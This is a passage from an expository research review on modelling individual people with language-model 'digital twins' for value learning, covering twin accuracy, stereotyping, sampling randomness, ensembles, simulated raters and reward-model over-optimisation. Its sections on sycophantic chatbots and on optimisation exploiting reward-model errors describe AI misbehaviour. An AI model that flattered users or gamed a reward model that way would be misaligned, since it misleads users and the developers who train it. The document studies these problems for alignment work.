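The twins were poor at predicting which chatbot an individual would like best. A twin that read the person's own conversations picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, and a twin that held its own conversations picked it 32% of the time. Random choice would give 25%. People's own ratings and rankings from the same session agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Individual errors partly cancel when a developer averages over hundreds of twins, so the twins could help choose a chatbot for the general public. But an assistant that relied on Dana's twin to learn which chatbot she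 likes would be wrong more than half the time.

Many of the twins' rankings depended on the order of the chatbots in the prompt. When the twins held their own conversations, they ranked the first chatbot best 45% of the time and the last one 7%. People chose the chatbots in those positions on their screens 24% and 29% of the time. Kirk and colleagues attribute this to language models reading their input in sequence. They also note that building a twin from a short profile and GPT-4o is a basic method, so these figures don't show what the best current methods could achieve.

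### Predicting how a group divides

Some uses of person models need only the spread of opinion in a group. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets into a benchmark, or standard test, of how well models predict this spread. The datasets cover surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles, personality tests and ratings of jokes, with participants from more than 130 countries. A model reads a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, then predicts what share of the group chose each option.

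The score compares the model's prediction Q with the real distribution P and with U, an even split between the options:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U)).

TVD is the total variation distance, or the share of probability you would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse is negative. Suppose 60% of a group of nurses prefer offer A and the model predicts 70%. The prediction and an even split are both 0.1 away from the truth, so the score is 0. When a question divides people almost equally, even small errors get low scores, and for an exact tie the formula would divide by zero. The benchmark therefore replaces the denominator with its average over all the questions in a dataset. If that average were 0.25, the nurses' question would score 60.

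Among 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had the highest score at 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 both scored about 34.5, and ten models scored below zero. All of these models are old by now, and newer ones may well do better, because scores rose with size within each model family and, across eight models, closely followed scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. But letting a model reason for longer made almost no difference, and Claude's score fell slightly to 39.5.

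The models predicted stated opinions and self-descriptions better than choices between gambles or in moral dilemmas. Hu and colleagues connect this with other evidence that a language model's stated values don't match the actions it selects. They also suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to imitate people, who often choose by rules of thumb. People also write down their opinions far more often than their choices between lotteries, which is probably another reason for the gap. The benchmark's choices were hypothetical, so real money is not its only cause. For value learning, the opinions and self-descriptions that the models simulate better are also less complete evidence than choices. For example, Dana's twin may predict what she says about work and family more reliably than which job she takes.

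On this benchmark, assistant training helped most on questions where nearly everyone agrees, raising scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as people became more divided and disappeared when normalised entropy, a measure of disagreement, reached about 0.8, which for two options is roughly a 76–24 split. On more evenly divided questions, including any with a 60–40 split, base models tended to do better. Hu and colleagues estimate that assistant training adds about 6.5 points overall by making models follow instructions better, and subtracts 1.7 by making their predictions too decisive.

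Large assistant models still predicted people better than base models did overall, which seems to conflict with Binz and colleagues' finding that base models are better at this. But Binz and colleagues used the models' internal probabilities, while Hu and colleagues asked assistant models to write out percentages, which worked much better for those models than using their internal probabilities. An assistant can apparently report that a group is divided even when its own answers would be nearly unanimous.

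### Too little variety, too much stereotype

Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. They compare the language model to a prior belief about how anyone would answer, which a person's data only partly changes. In one experiment on choices between gambles, every twin in the Twin-2K-500 study picked the safer option, while the human participants were split.

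When twins do differ, they tend to differ along demographic lines. On a scale from 0 to 1, Peng and colleagues found that full twins' answers were an average distance of 0.13 from those of twins given only demographic facts, but 0.25 from those of the real people. A twin of Dana built from 500 of her answers would resemble a typical woman of her age, income and politics more than it resembled Dana. Hu and colleagues found that models' scores fell when a prompt named a particular group, by about 10 points for groups defined by how religious they are and about 1 point for gender. They chose questions on which groups differ, so these losses are probably larger than usual.

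Park and colleagues measured how far richer data reduce these and other distortions.

| Distortion | Twins with demographic facts | Twins with interview and survey | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Error in the average answer, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average strength of correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
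| Average strength of correlation between attitudes and political ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
| Pull towards the choice that earns the most | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Twins given only demographic facts have views that are too predictable from their politics. If a twin favours gun control, the AI can guess its views on religion and taxes more easily than a real person's. Adding interviews and surveys removes about 60% of this excess predictability. It also reverses the preference for stereotypes that Peng and colleagues found. Twins with this added information agreed with the real person 3.6 percentage points more often than with a prediction from the person's demographic facts.

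In Peng and colleagues' study, accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes or moderate politics. In the Stanford study, the more detailed twins' accuracy gaps by education, income and ideology were no larger than the corresponding gaps in people's own consistency. However, the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points.

### Answers that know too much

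The Twin-2K-500 study showed participants a high or low number, then asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations. People's guesses moved towards the number they had seen. But 98.8% of their digital twins gave the correct answer, 54, and the number shown had no effect. The usual explanation is that a language model can't set aside what it knows. In other tasks, the same tendency makes the twins too rational. When asked to predict a series of random events, all the twins chose the strategy that would be right most often, while only about 30% of people did.

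This problem persists in newer models, although they vary a great deal. Zhang and Ma tested 16 effects, of which DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 and Gemma-4-31B-it only 5. Testing models on famous experiments can also hide the problem. Peng and colleagues found that twins showed a strong bias towards the default option in a well-known experiment, but not in a new one designed to produce the same bias. The published result was probably in the model's training data, so the twins may have repeated it without sharing the human tendency behind it.

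Fine-tuning changed the twins' errors in the money games but didn't reduce them. Prompted twins tended to choose whatever earned the most, while fine-tuned twins contributed more than the people they copied. The fine-tuned twins also gave nearly the same answer for everybody, so their slightly better accuracy was little evidence that they captured any individual's behavior.

### Agreement and push-back

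An assistant model playing a user tends to keep behaving like an assistant. Kirk and colleagues had another language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much each user flattered the chatbot or agreed with it without good reason. Real people averaged 1.2 and their simulated twins 3.4. The twins also sounded much less natural, scoring 2.3 compared with 7.3, and often repeated phrases from their own profiles.

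These manners also changed how the chatbots behaved. In real conversations, flattery from one side slightly increased flattery from the other at the next turn. With simulated users, a chatbot became less flattering after the user became more flattering. A developer who tested a chatbot on simulated users could miss how flattery builds up with real people.

Newer simulators have a different problem, which Huang (2026) measured in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* Huang selected 1,777 real ChatGPT conversations in which the assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user believed. GPT-6 Luna wrote the user's next message, and a language model judged whether each real or simulated message disputed what the assistant had said.

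| Source of the next message | Push-back after a challenge | Push-back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |

Real users pushed back 12 percentage points more often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it endorsed their belief, while the simulator pushed back equally often in both cases. The simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. When the assistant endorsed a belief, the simulator pushed back 16% of the time if the judge considered the belief correct and 58% if incorrect. Real users pushed back 7% and 12% of the time, respectively. In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant partly agreed. The real user then repeated the argument, but the simulated user explained why it was wrong.

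Part of the 12-point difference may come from how the judge classified replies. After a challenge, the simulator often wrote "I meant ...", which the judge counted as a clarification. In about half of a small sample of these replies, the simulated user was insisting on the original point, and counting such replies as push-back reduces the difference to between 5 and 8 points. The judge was also from the same model family as the simulator, and the difference almost disappeared with one alternative judge.

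Other simulators responded to disagreement more like people do, but objected too often overall. Claude Opus 5.5 pushed back after 43% of challenges and 24% of endorsements. Showing GPT-6 Luna examples of real users' replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to theirs, but it still didn't distinguish challenges from endorsements. Telling it to use only knowledge the user had shown, and to react to whether the assistant agreed, restored a realistic difference between the two. Huang warns that the simulator may just have followed the instruction to react to agreement, because it still disputed challenges it judged wrong.

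Suppose an AI checks its understanding of Dana by telling her digital twin, "So you care more about pay than about time at home." If Dana would disagree, the twin should object. A twin that mainly corrects factual errors might accept the statement, since there is no fact to check, but object to a harmless mistake about bus times.

### Views that assistant training discourages

Developers train assistants to be considerate, trustworthy and careful with contested subjects, but people don't always behave this way. When predicting people's answers about manipulating others or believing in conspiracies, even the best models in Hu and colleagues' benchmark were often less accurate than a guess that spread answers equally across the options. The researchers suspect that the training suppresses answers that admit to manipulation or belief in conspiracies, even when the model is only describing a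 group.

In the Twin-2K-500 study, the twins' answers differed sharply from people's on two questions. One described a flu that kills 10% of the people it affects and a vaccine that prevents it but kills 5%. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of their twins. On the other question, about 45% of people supported increasing deportations, while 74% of the twins opposed it. Toubia and colleagues suggest that the twins may trust medicine too much, and that language models may have trouble expressing conservative views on polarised topics.

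When people and twins in Kirk and colleagues' study chose their own subjects, only the people raised abortion, immigration to Britain or the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The twins tended to choose safer topics, such as remote work and universal basic income. An AI that relies on a twin to raise the subjects that matter to a person might therefore miss these.

The political part of this distortion seems to have shrunk. With Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues found almost no average lean towards liberal or conservative answers on 92 questions related to ideology, even for twins given only demographic facts. But errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average, and General Social Survey questions are milder than a test of whether someone enjoys manipulating people.

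### The errors that matter most for learning preferences

An AI that compares options can tolerate some of these errors. If Dana's twin rates every job one point too high, jobs A and B keep their order. Presenting the options in random order stops position bias from favouring one of them on average. Errors are more serious when they favour an option because of what it contains. Peng and colleagues found that twins accepted hiring algorithms more readily than people did, so a twin might recommend an employer that uses these algorithms even though the person it models would hate that.

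For an AI that serves one person, too little variety is probably the worst distortion, because it leads the AI to treat Dana as an average nurse. Stretching all the twins' answers until they vary as much as people's would not fix this. It would produce the right number of unusual twins without showing whether Dana herself is unusual. For an AI that serves a whole population, errors about individuals are acceptable if they cancel out, as they largely did in the chatbot rankings. The loss of discouraged views is a bigger problem for such an AI, because the same opinions are missing from every twin that should express them.

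If Dana's twin contains knowledge that she lacks, it could keep an AI from detecting her false beliefs. Suppose the AI checks for them by asking the twin how many nurses Dana expects on the ward. If the twin gives the real staffing level instead of the number Dana expects, the AI will conclude that she is well informed and treat her choice of job as sound. A twin that is more rational than Dana may also choose better than she would, but it will do so by standard economic reasoning, which needn't reflect what she cares about.

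Richer data and fine-tuning have reduced most of the distortions that Park and colleagues measured. Adding the interview and survey closed a median of 53.5% of the gaps between real people and twins given only demographic facts. Fine-tuning on the rich data raised this to 69%, while fine-tuning on demographic facts alone closed 28%. A newer language model doesn't necessarily improve every measure. With only demographic facts in the prompt, the older GPT-4o twins varied almost as much as real people, while the Claude Opus 5.5 twins had only 70% of people's spread.

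## What does the randomness in the answers do to the estimate?

Getting more answers from a twin reduces sampling noise but not model error, so an AI that consults a twin needs to determine which is larger before asking for more.

Suppose Dana's assistant is thinking of turning down weekend shifts for her without checking each time. The real Dana would approve on 70% of ordinary days (p = 0.70), and her model approves 62% of the time (q = 0.62). The assistant knows neither number and sees only k yes-or-no answers from the model.

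### How many answers are worth drawing?

Let f be the share of the k answers that approve. As before, the assistant's error, f − p, is the sampling noise, f − q, plus the model error, q − p. Squaring this sum gives

(f − p)² = (f − q)² + 2(f − q)(q − p) + (q − p)².

If the assistant repeated the whole exercise many times, f would average q, so the middle term would average zero. A single answer, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, has a variance of q(1 − q), and averaging k independent answers divides this by k. The mean squared error is therefore

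(q − p)² + q(1 − q)/k.

The first term is the squared model error, which is 0.08² or 0.0064 for any number of answers. Only the second term shrinks.

| Answers drawn (k) | Squared model error | Sampling term | Typical error in the approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0064 | 0.2356 | 49 points |
| 10 | 0.0064 | 0.0236 | 17 points |
| 37 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 | 11 points |
| 100 | 0.0064 | 0.0024 | 9 points |
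| 1,000 | 0.0064 | 0.0002 | 8 points |

The two terms are equal at about 37 answers. Increasing the number of answers from 10 to 100 reduces the error by about 8 points, but increasing it from 100 to 1,000 reduces it by only about one more, and no number of answers brings it below 8 points. Developers who can see the model's internal probabilities could read 0.62 directly instead of sampling, but their estimate would still be off by 8 points.

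The formula assumes that the answers are independent. A model that can see its earlier answers tends to repeat them, so the assistant has to start a new conversation for each answer. If every pair of answers had a correlation of 0.1, an estimate from a hundred answers would be about as precise as one from nine independent answers.

Too many answers can also make the assistant overconfident. After 1,000 answers, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.59 to 0.65, which excludes the true value of 0.70. How much the model's error matters depends on the rule for acting. If the assistant acts whenever most answers approve, the error is harmless, because 0.62 and 0.70 are both above a half. With ten answers, the assistant would wrongly refuse about 13% of the time, and with a hundred it would almost never do so. If the assistant instead acts only when at least two thirds of the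 answers approve, the error matters, because Dana's true rate of 0.70 meets that standard but her model's rate of 0.62 doesn't. With ten answers, the assistant would still reach the right decision by luck about 43% of the time. With a thousand, it would reach the right decision only about once in a thousand attempts.

The assistant can't work out the crossover at 37 for itself, because the calculation uses p. Huang and colleagues estimate a useful number of answers from other questions that real people have already answered. They simulate answers to those questions and look for the largest k at which the confidence intervals still contain the human results often enough. They prove that this number is inversely proportional to a measure of the mismatch,

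(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)),

taken at a level that most questions don't exceed. For Dana's question, the measure is 0.027, and its reciprocal is 37, the same as the crossover.

Huang and colleagues compare a language model to a call centre that secretly employs a small group of real people. Someone who kept calling would eventually learn the group's average opinion precisely, but nothing about anyone outside it. By their estimate, GPT-4o's answers to American opinion questions are as informative as those of about 58 people. On school mathematics questions, none of the eight models tested was much more informative than 20 pupils. These models are now old, and the figures apply to populations, but the same arithmetic works for one person. About 33 independent answers from the real Dana would give as small an error as unlimited answers from her model, since 0.70 × 0.30 / 33 is also 0.0064.

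### From an approval rate to the strength of a preference

A value-learning system often needs to know how much Dana prefers one option, so that it can weigh this against other things. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry rule, which is the reward-model formula in reverse. It reads the difference in utility between two options, meaning how much more the person values one of them, from the probability of choosing it:

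utility difference = ln(p / (1 − p)).

For the real Dana, the difference in value between turning down weekend shifts and accepting them is ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85. For her model it is ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. An error of 8 percentage points has made her preference look about 42% weaker than it is. Suppose turning down the shifts would also annoy a colleague, which the question didn't mention, and that this lowers the value of turning them down by 0.6 on the same scale. The assistant should still turn them down, because 0.85 is more than 0.6, but if it relies on the model's 0.49, it will accept them.

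If the model shrank every preference by 42%, no comparison would change, because utility has no natural unit and the Bradley–Terry rule in effect uses the randomness of the answers as one. But if the model is noisier than the person on some questions and steadier on others, the estimate gives too little weight to its preferences on the noisier questions.

Errors in the model's choice probabilities also matter more near 0% and 100%. If Dana would choose an option 99% of the time and the model chooses it 97% of the time, the estimated utility difference falls from 4.6 to 3.5. The same two-point error near 50% would change the estimate by less than 0.1.

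Having the model always give its most likely answer would remove the randomness but create a different, larger error. The model would approve every time, and the rule would give ln(1/0), which is infinite. Dana's mild preference about weekend shifts would look as strong as her refusal to endanger patients. Statisticians often avoid infinities by adding half an imaginary answer to each side, but this doesn't recover the strength of the preference, because the estimate would depend on how often the assistant had asked. After ten identical answers, the estimated utility difference would be ln(10.5/0.5), or 3.0, and after a thousand it would be 7.6.

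### Turning the randomness up or down

Developers can adjust a language model's randomness with two settings. Temperature rescales the probabilities of the possible next pieces of text before the software picks one. When the answer is a single yes or no, a temperature of T divides the model's log-odds by T:

new log-odds = ln(q / (1 − q)) / T.

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A temperature near 0 makes the model give its most likely answer every time, and a very high one makes both answers almost equally likely. At a temperature of 0.2, Dana's model would answer yes 92% of the time instead of 62%. The other setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely pieces of text whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, Dana's model would always answer yes, because yes has a probability of 0.62. With a threshold of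 0.9, it would keep both answers at their original probabilities.

In principle, temperature could correct the error about weekend shifts, since a setting of 0.58 turns the model's 0.62 into 0.70. This works only because the model's probability happens to be closer to 50% than Dana's. If she would approve 55% of the time, the same setting would make the error larger. No temperature can correct a model that gives the wrong answer the higher probability, because dividing the log-odds by a positive number never changes which answer is more likely.

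*What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) tested both settings on data from 12 real design studies with 3,431 participants and 45 tasks. The studies were first-click tests, in which participants see a picture of a web page or app and show where they would click to complete a task. GPT-4.1 received the same pictures and a list of the things people could click on. In the main version, a single prompt described the whole group of participants, and the model wrote out how many of them would click on each item.

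The item with the most simulated clicks matched the human favourite in 71% of tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly from the human one in 53%. The simulated clicks were also too concentrated. On a scale from 0, where everyone clicks the same item, to 1, where clicks are spread evenly, they averaged 0.43 and the human clicks averaged 0.61. Cutting either temperature or top-p from 1 to 0.2 did not significantly change how well the clicks matched. Each change made the written comments less varied, and cutting top-p also made them easier to read.

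This doesn't show that temperature is unimportant in general. In the main version, the variety was in the numbers the model wrote down, which temperature affects only indirectly. Kuric and colleagues, who are affiliated with UXtweak, the research platform that supplied the data, also ran each version only once and never tried a temperature above 1. A more informative test simulated participants one at a time, at a temperature of 1. The spread fell to 0.02, and in most tasks every simulated participant clicked the same item, because the model was almost certain of its choice and random sampling had little effect.

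*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) makes the same point about a language experiment in which a model gave the top rating in every trial of one condition at a temperature of 1. It explains that temperature can only spread out probabilities the model already has. If a model gives one answer a probability of 0.9999, doubling the temperature to 2 lowers this only to 0.99.

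Asking for percentages is a way around this. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 psychology experiments. They found that repeated answers from the same model hardly varied, so to compare distributions they asked each model to estimate how people's answers would divide. An assistant could ask the model on how many of 100 ordinary days Dana would approve. One reply would then replace a hundred draws, with little sampling noise. But the number would be a forecast about Dana instead of a simulation of her, and it could be wrong in different ways.

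Raising the temperature has had mixed results. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an operations-management experiment in which a higher temperature spread out the model's clustered answers and brought them closer to people's. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, found the opposite with three newer models. They gave each model a real person's answers to one questionnaire, had it fill in another, and checked whether the two sets of scores were correlated across people as strongly as in the human data. The average error in these correlations grew whenever they raised the temperature above its default, rising from 0.25 to 0.36 for Llama 3.1.

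The two results are compatible. Adding the same randomness to every simulated person widens the spread of the group's answers, which is all the operations experiment measured. But it doesn't match unusual answers to unusual people, and it blurs any real differences between people that the model had captured. Information about individuals worked better. On one questionnaire, Lee and Wang measured the variety of answers in bits, with a maximum of 2.32. Real people scored 2.20, and a model with no information about anyone scored 1.24. Giving the model real people's answers to a personality test raised its score to 2.01 at the same temperature.

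Very high temperatures can also produce unusable answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) treats temperature as a compromise between too little variety and too many invalid replies, with no naturally correct value. Inferring the strength of a preference from sampled answers is therefore risky unless the temperature has been checked against real people's answers. A developer who changes the temperature for an unrelated reason also changes every utility difference the system infers.

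### Uncertainty about which model is right

So far the assistant has used one model of Dana, but the data on her might fit several. Suppose they fit three equally well, and the models approve of turning down shifts with probabilities of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74. If the assistant picks a model at random and draws one answer, the variance of that answer has two parts. This is the law of total variance:

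variance of an answer = average variance within a model + variance between the models' averages.

The variances within the three models are 0.2500, 0.2356 and 0.1924, which average 0.2260. The variance between their probabilities of 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74 is 0.0096. The total is 0.2356, the same as for a single model with a probability of 0.62. Answers from randomly chosen models therefore look just like answers from that single model. To tell the difference, the assistant has to keep track of which model gave each answer.

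Repeated sampling from one model reduces only the part within the model. A thousand answers from the first model would show very clearly that its probability is 0.50, and nothing about whether the first model is the right one. A set of several models, called an ensemble, reduces the other part. If the assistant draws k answers from each of m models, chosen at random from the same range, its mean squared error is

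(q̄ − p)² + B/m + W/(mk).

Here q̄ is the average probability across all such models, B is the variance between them and W is the average variance within them. With 100 answers from one model, the expected squared error is 0.0064 + 0.0096 + 0.0023, so the estimate is typically off by about 14 percentage points. With ten answers from each of ten models, the middle term falls to 0.0010 and the typical error to about 10 points. Both cases use 100 answers, so an assistant that can collect only a limited number should usually spread its questions over many models.

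Differences between models seem to be large in practice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examined language models that judge other models' replies. At a temperature of 1, a judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time. A developer who ran one judge repeatedly would miss the larger disagreement between judges.

Using an ensemble doesn't reduce (q̄ − p)², the error that its members share. If Dana never mentioned in her interview that she finds weekend shifts exhausting, every model built from it will underestimate how much she wants to avoid them, even if the models agree perfectly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement between judges reveals the errors peculiar to each judge but can't reveal an error common to all of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a related result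 for ensembles of reward models. As an ensemble grows, a chatbot trained on its average score approaches the best possible result if the members' errors cancel out. If the members share a bias, the chatbot approaches the result of training on that bias.

How the members differ therefore matters more than how many there are. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compares two kinds of reward model ensemble. In one kind, the members shared their pretraining and differed only in the random starting point of fine-tuning. In the other, they were also pretrained separately. Both kinds did better than a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more, but some mistakes remained because every member made them. An ensemble built from ten prompts to the same language model about the same interview would probably be less varied than either kind. A better ensemble for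 Dana would combine different language models with different evidence, such as her interview, her messages and her past choices of shift.

### Raters that are too consistent

Randomness also matters when a developer uses simulated people to train another system. The best-known evidence comes from *AlpacaFarm*, the Stanford simulator of human raters, for which Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) first tried a single GPT-4 prompt. The prompt was an excellent stand-in as measured by agreement with the majority of human raters, which it matched 65% of the time, about as often as another human did (66%).

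However, the GPT-4 prompt was far too consistent compared with people. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a further judgement differed from the majority of three others, and found a rate of 35% for people and 10% for the prompt. Using 13 different simulated raters raised the simulated rate to 26%. Reversing a random quarter of their judgements raised it to 43%, somewhat above the human rate.

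When Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on human ratings, people's opinion of the replies improved for a while and then declined, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. This pattern, called over-optimisation, also occurred with the 13 noisy raters, but not with the single GPT-4 prompt. A developer relying on that prompt would have concluded that it was safe to train for much longer. With the prompt, generating 1,024 replies and keeping the highest-scoring one also looked much better than reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning did better with human ratings. Dubois and colleagues suggest that people's inconsistency makes the reward model less accurate, which gives the chatbot more errors to exploit. The reversed judgements seemed to be enough to reproduce over-optimisation, although the effect was strongest when the raters also varied.

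But the more realistic raters trained a worse chatbot. People preferred its replies to those of a reference model 43% of the time, compared with 44% before this training, 50% for a chatbot trained on ratings from the single GPT-4 prompt, and 55% for one trained on real human ratings. So a developer needs human-like noise in the simulation to predict how a training method will behave with real people, but is better off without it when training a chatbot for release.

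The added noise makes the raters' preferences look weaker, although Dubois and colleagues regard it as unbiased because it leaves the underlying preferences unchanged. It does not change which reply the raters seem to prefer. Reversing a quarter of the judgements turns a probability p into 0.25 + 0.5p. A preference of 90% becomes 70%, and its utility difference under the Bradley–Terry rule falls from 2.2 to 0.85. Even a unanimous preference becomes 75%, so no difference can exceed 1.1. A system that learned Dana's values from such answers would underestimate how strongly she holds them.

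Later work suggests that AlpacaFarm's noise was realistic in amount but too simple in form. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, put the share of noisy comparisons in alignment data at 20 to 40%, which includes AlpacaFarm's 25%. But real inconsistency varies from person to person. Ghafouri and colleagues analysed 100 people's ratings of how harmful various requests to a chatbot were. Those who rated similar requests more consistently gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than less consistent raters. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Randomly reversing answers can't reproduce this pattern, because it affects all raters equally and doesn't shift the results in any particular direction on average. A better simulator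 would give each rater their own level of consistency and make them less consistent on some questions than on others.

### Is the variation part of the preference?

The real Dana refuses on 30% of days, and it isn't obvious how an AI should interpret this. She might consistently want to avoid weekend shifts but sometimes refuse because she misread the question or answered in a hurry. In that case the refusals are noise, and the assistant should conclude that she approves. The utility difference of 0.85 would then mostly measure how carefully she answers. If she made fewer mistakes, the difference would rise, even though she wouldn't want her weekends free any more than before.

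Alternatively, she might refuse when the rent is due and she needs the extra pay. Both answers would then express what she wants, and averaging them would lose part of that. Ghafouri and colleagues accept a version of this reading. They consider it reasonable to treat choosing A in 75% of contexts as a weak preference for A and to train on it.

They warn that the same formula would accept answers with no preference behind them. One person in their data rated an identical exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. That person probably had no opinion to measure, although the average of 53 looks like a lukewarm one. Another person rated a neutral reply about whether a celebrity was a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. That reply could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive, so both ratings may have been sincere. Ghafouri and colleagues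 examined 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 as having no real preference behind them and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. They inferred these categories from the content of the exchanges, without asking the raters, so the proportions are rough.

A perfect model of Dana would reproduce her refusals whatever their cause, so counting its answers can't show whether the refusals reflect her needs or are slips. The assistant could instead vary the circumstances it describes to the model. If refusals become common when the description mentions rent and rare when it doesn't, they probably reflect her needs. If they are equally common in every situation but disappear when the simulated Dana has time to reread the question, they are more likely to be slips. This test works only if the model has learned how the real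 Dana responds to such details.

The cause of the randomness affects which summary of the answers the assistant should use. A single random answer is right for simulating a conversation or a crowd, where variety is useful. It is a poor basis for a decision, because 38% of the time it would be a refusal of something Dana usually wants. The average suits an AI that compares options by their expected ratings, such as Christiano's approval-directed agent. It can mislead when opinions are split. For example, if Dana would rate a plan 1 on half of days and 7 on the other half, the average is 4, a rating she never gives. The most likely answer makes sense if the variation is noise and somebody has to choose once, but using it means treating a 51% preference the same as a 99% one.

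None of the three would serve Dana well on weekend shifts if the rent explains her refusals. The assistant would do better to turn down shifts that fall early in the month and ask her about those just before the rent is due.

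## What happens when an AI relies on the model heavily?

So far, Dana's assistant has used its model to evaluate choices she already faced. It could also use the model to search, for example by rating every nursing job in the country, or ten thousand schedules the assistant has invented, and acting on the option with the highest rating. The model's errors do more damage in a search than in a survey, because errors in opposite directions mostly cancel in a survey, while a search tends to pick the options the model overrates.

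*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026) fine-tuned language models on pilot data from two vaccination trials. For most groups in the trials, the simulated vaccination rate was within sampling error of the real one, but the models did not reproduce the effects of the interventions. A health service could have used the models to estimate how many people would get vaccinated, but not to choose an intervention.

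### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose the model rates 100 job offers. Each offer's true value to Dana is a random draw from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's error on each offer is an independent draw from the same distribution, and the offer's score is its true value plus the error. The error averaged over all 100 offers is typically only about 0.1.

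The assistant takes the offer with the highest score, which is 3.55 on average. That offer's true value averages only 1.77, because the top-scoring offer is usually both good and overrated. The best of the 100 offers is worth 2.51 on average, so the model's errors leave Dana about 0.73 worse off.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. When values and errors both average zero, it is

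expected value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

Here the two variances are equal, so the expected value is half the score. Now suppose half of the error variance is sampling noise, because the assistant collected only a few ratings of each offer. If it collects many more, the error variance falls to 0.5 and the chosen offer is worth 2.05. Sampling noise therefore accounted for 0.27 of the loss, and model error accounts for the other 0.46.

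With the original errors, searching more widely finds better offers, but it also increases the overestimate:

| Offers rated | Score of the chosen offer | Its true value | Value of the best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The overestimate can do harm even when the chosen option is a good one. If Dana would lose 2.5 points on this scale by leaving her present job, an assistant that relied on the score of 3.55 would move her to a job worth 1.77, leaving her 0.73 points worse off.

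An assistant that knew how large the model's errors were could avoid this mistake by halving every score. Halving wouldn't change the order of the offers, but if the model is less reliable on some offers than on others, the correction can change it. A score of 3 with an error variance of 1 implies an expected value of 1.5, while a score of 4 with an error variance of 4 implies only 0.8, so the assistant should prefer the offer with the lower score.

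### When more searching makes the result worse

In this example a wider search always helps at least a little, but in experiments with reward models it has often helped only up to a point. Gao and his co-authors at OpenAI wanted to measure this. Human ratings of every reply would have cost too much, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it compare 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models on most of these comparisons.

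They then optimised a chatbot's replies against the smaller models. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot writes n replies and the software keeps the one with the highest rating. The smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the score from the model playing the human rose at first and then fell. This score was the true one for the purposes of the experiment. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true score followed

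R = d(α − βd).

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised replies and the chatbot's original ones. For best-of-n, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. α describes the early benefit of optimising, and β describes the harm that eventually outweighs it. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. If the gain peaked at 100 replies, for instance, the formula implies that it would disappear at about 5 million. Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them further before the gain peaked.

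Normally distributed errors of equal size can't produce such a decline. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to replies unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation. They also left out any difference between people's ratings and what people want, because a neural network stood in for the human.

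Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter model in the human's place and asked how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M. They proved that the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread of true values, and p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a request. M comparisons can involve at most 2M replies, and the system has no evidence about the others. It therefore resembles someone choosing the best of a limited set of random draws, as in the job-offer example. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%. In the experiments, the best true score grew with the square root of ln M, as the theory predicts, and a similar pattern held when random noise reversed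 about a third of the comparisons.

Having Dana's model make 300,000 comparisons overnight wouldn't get around this limit, because they would contain no new information about her.

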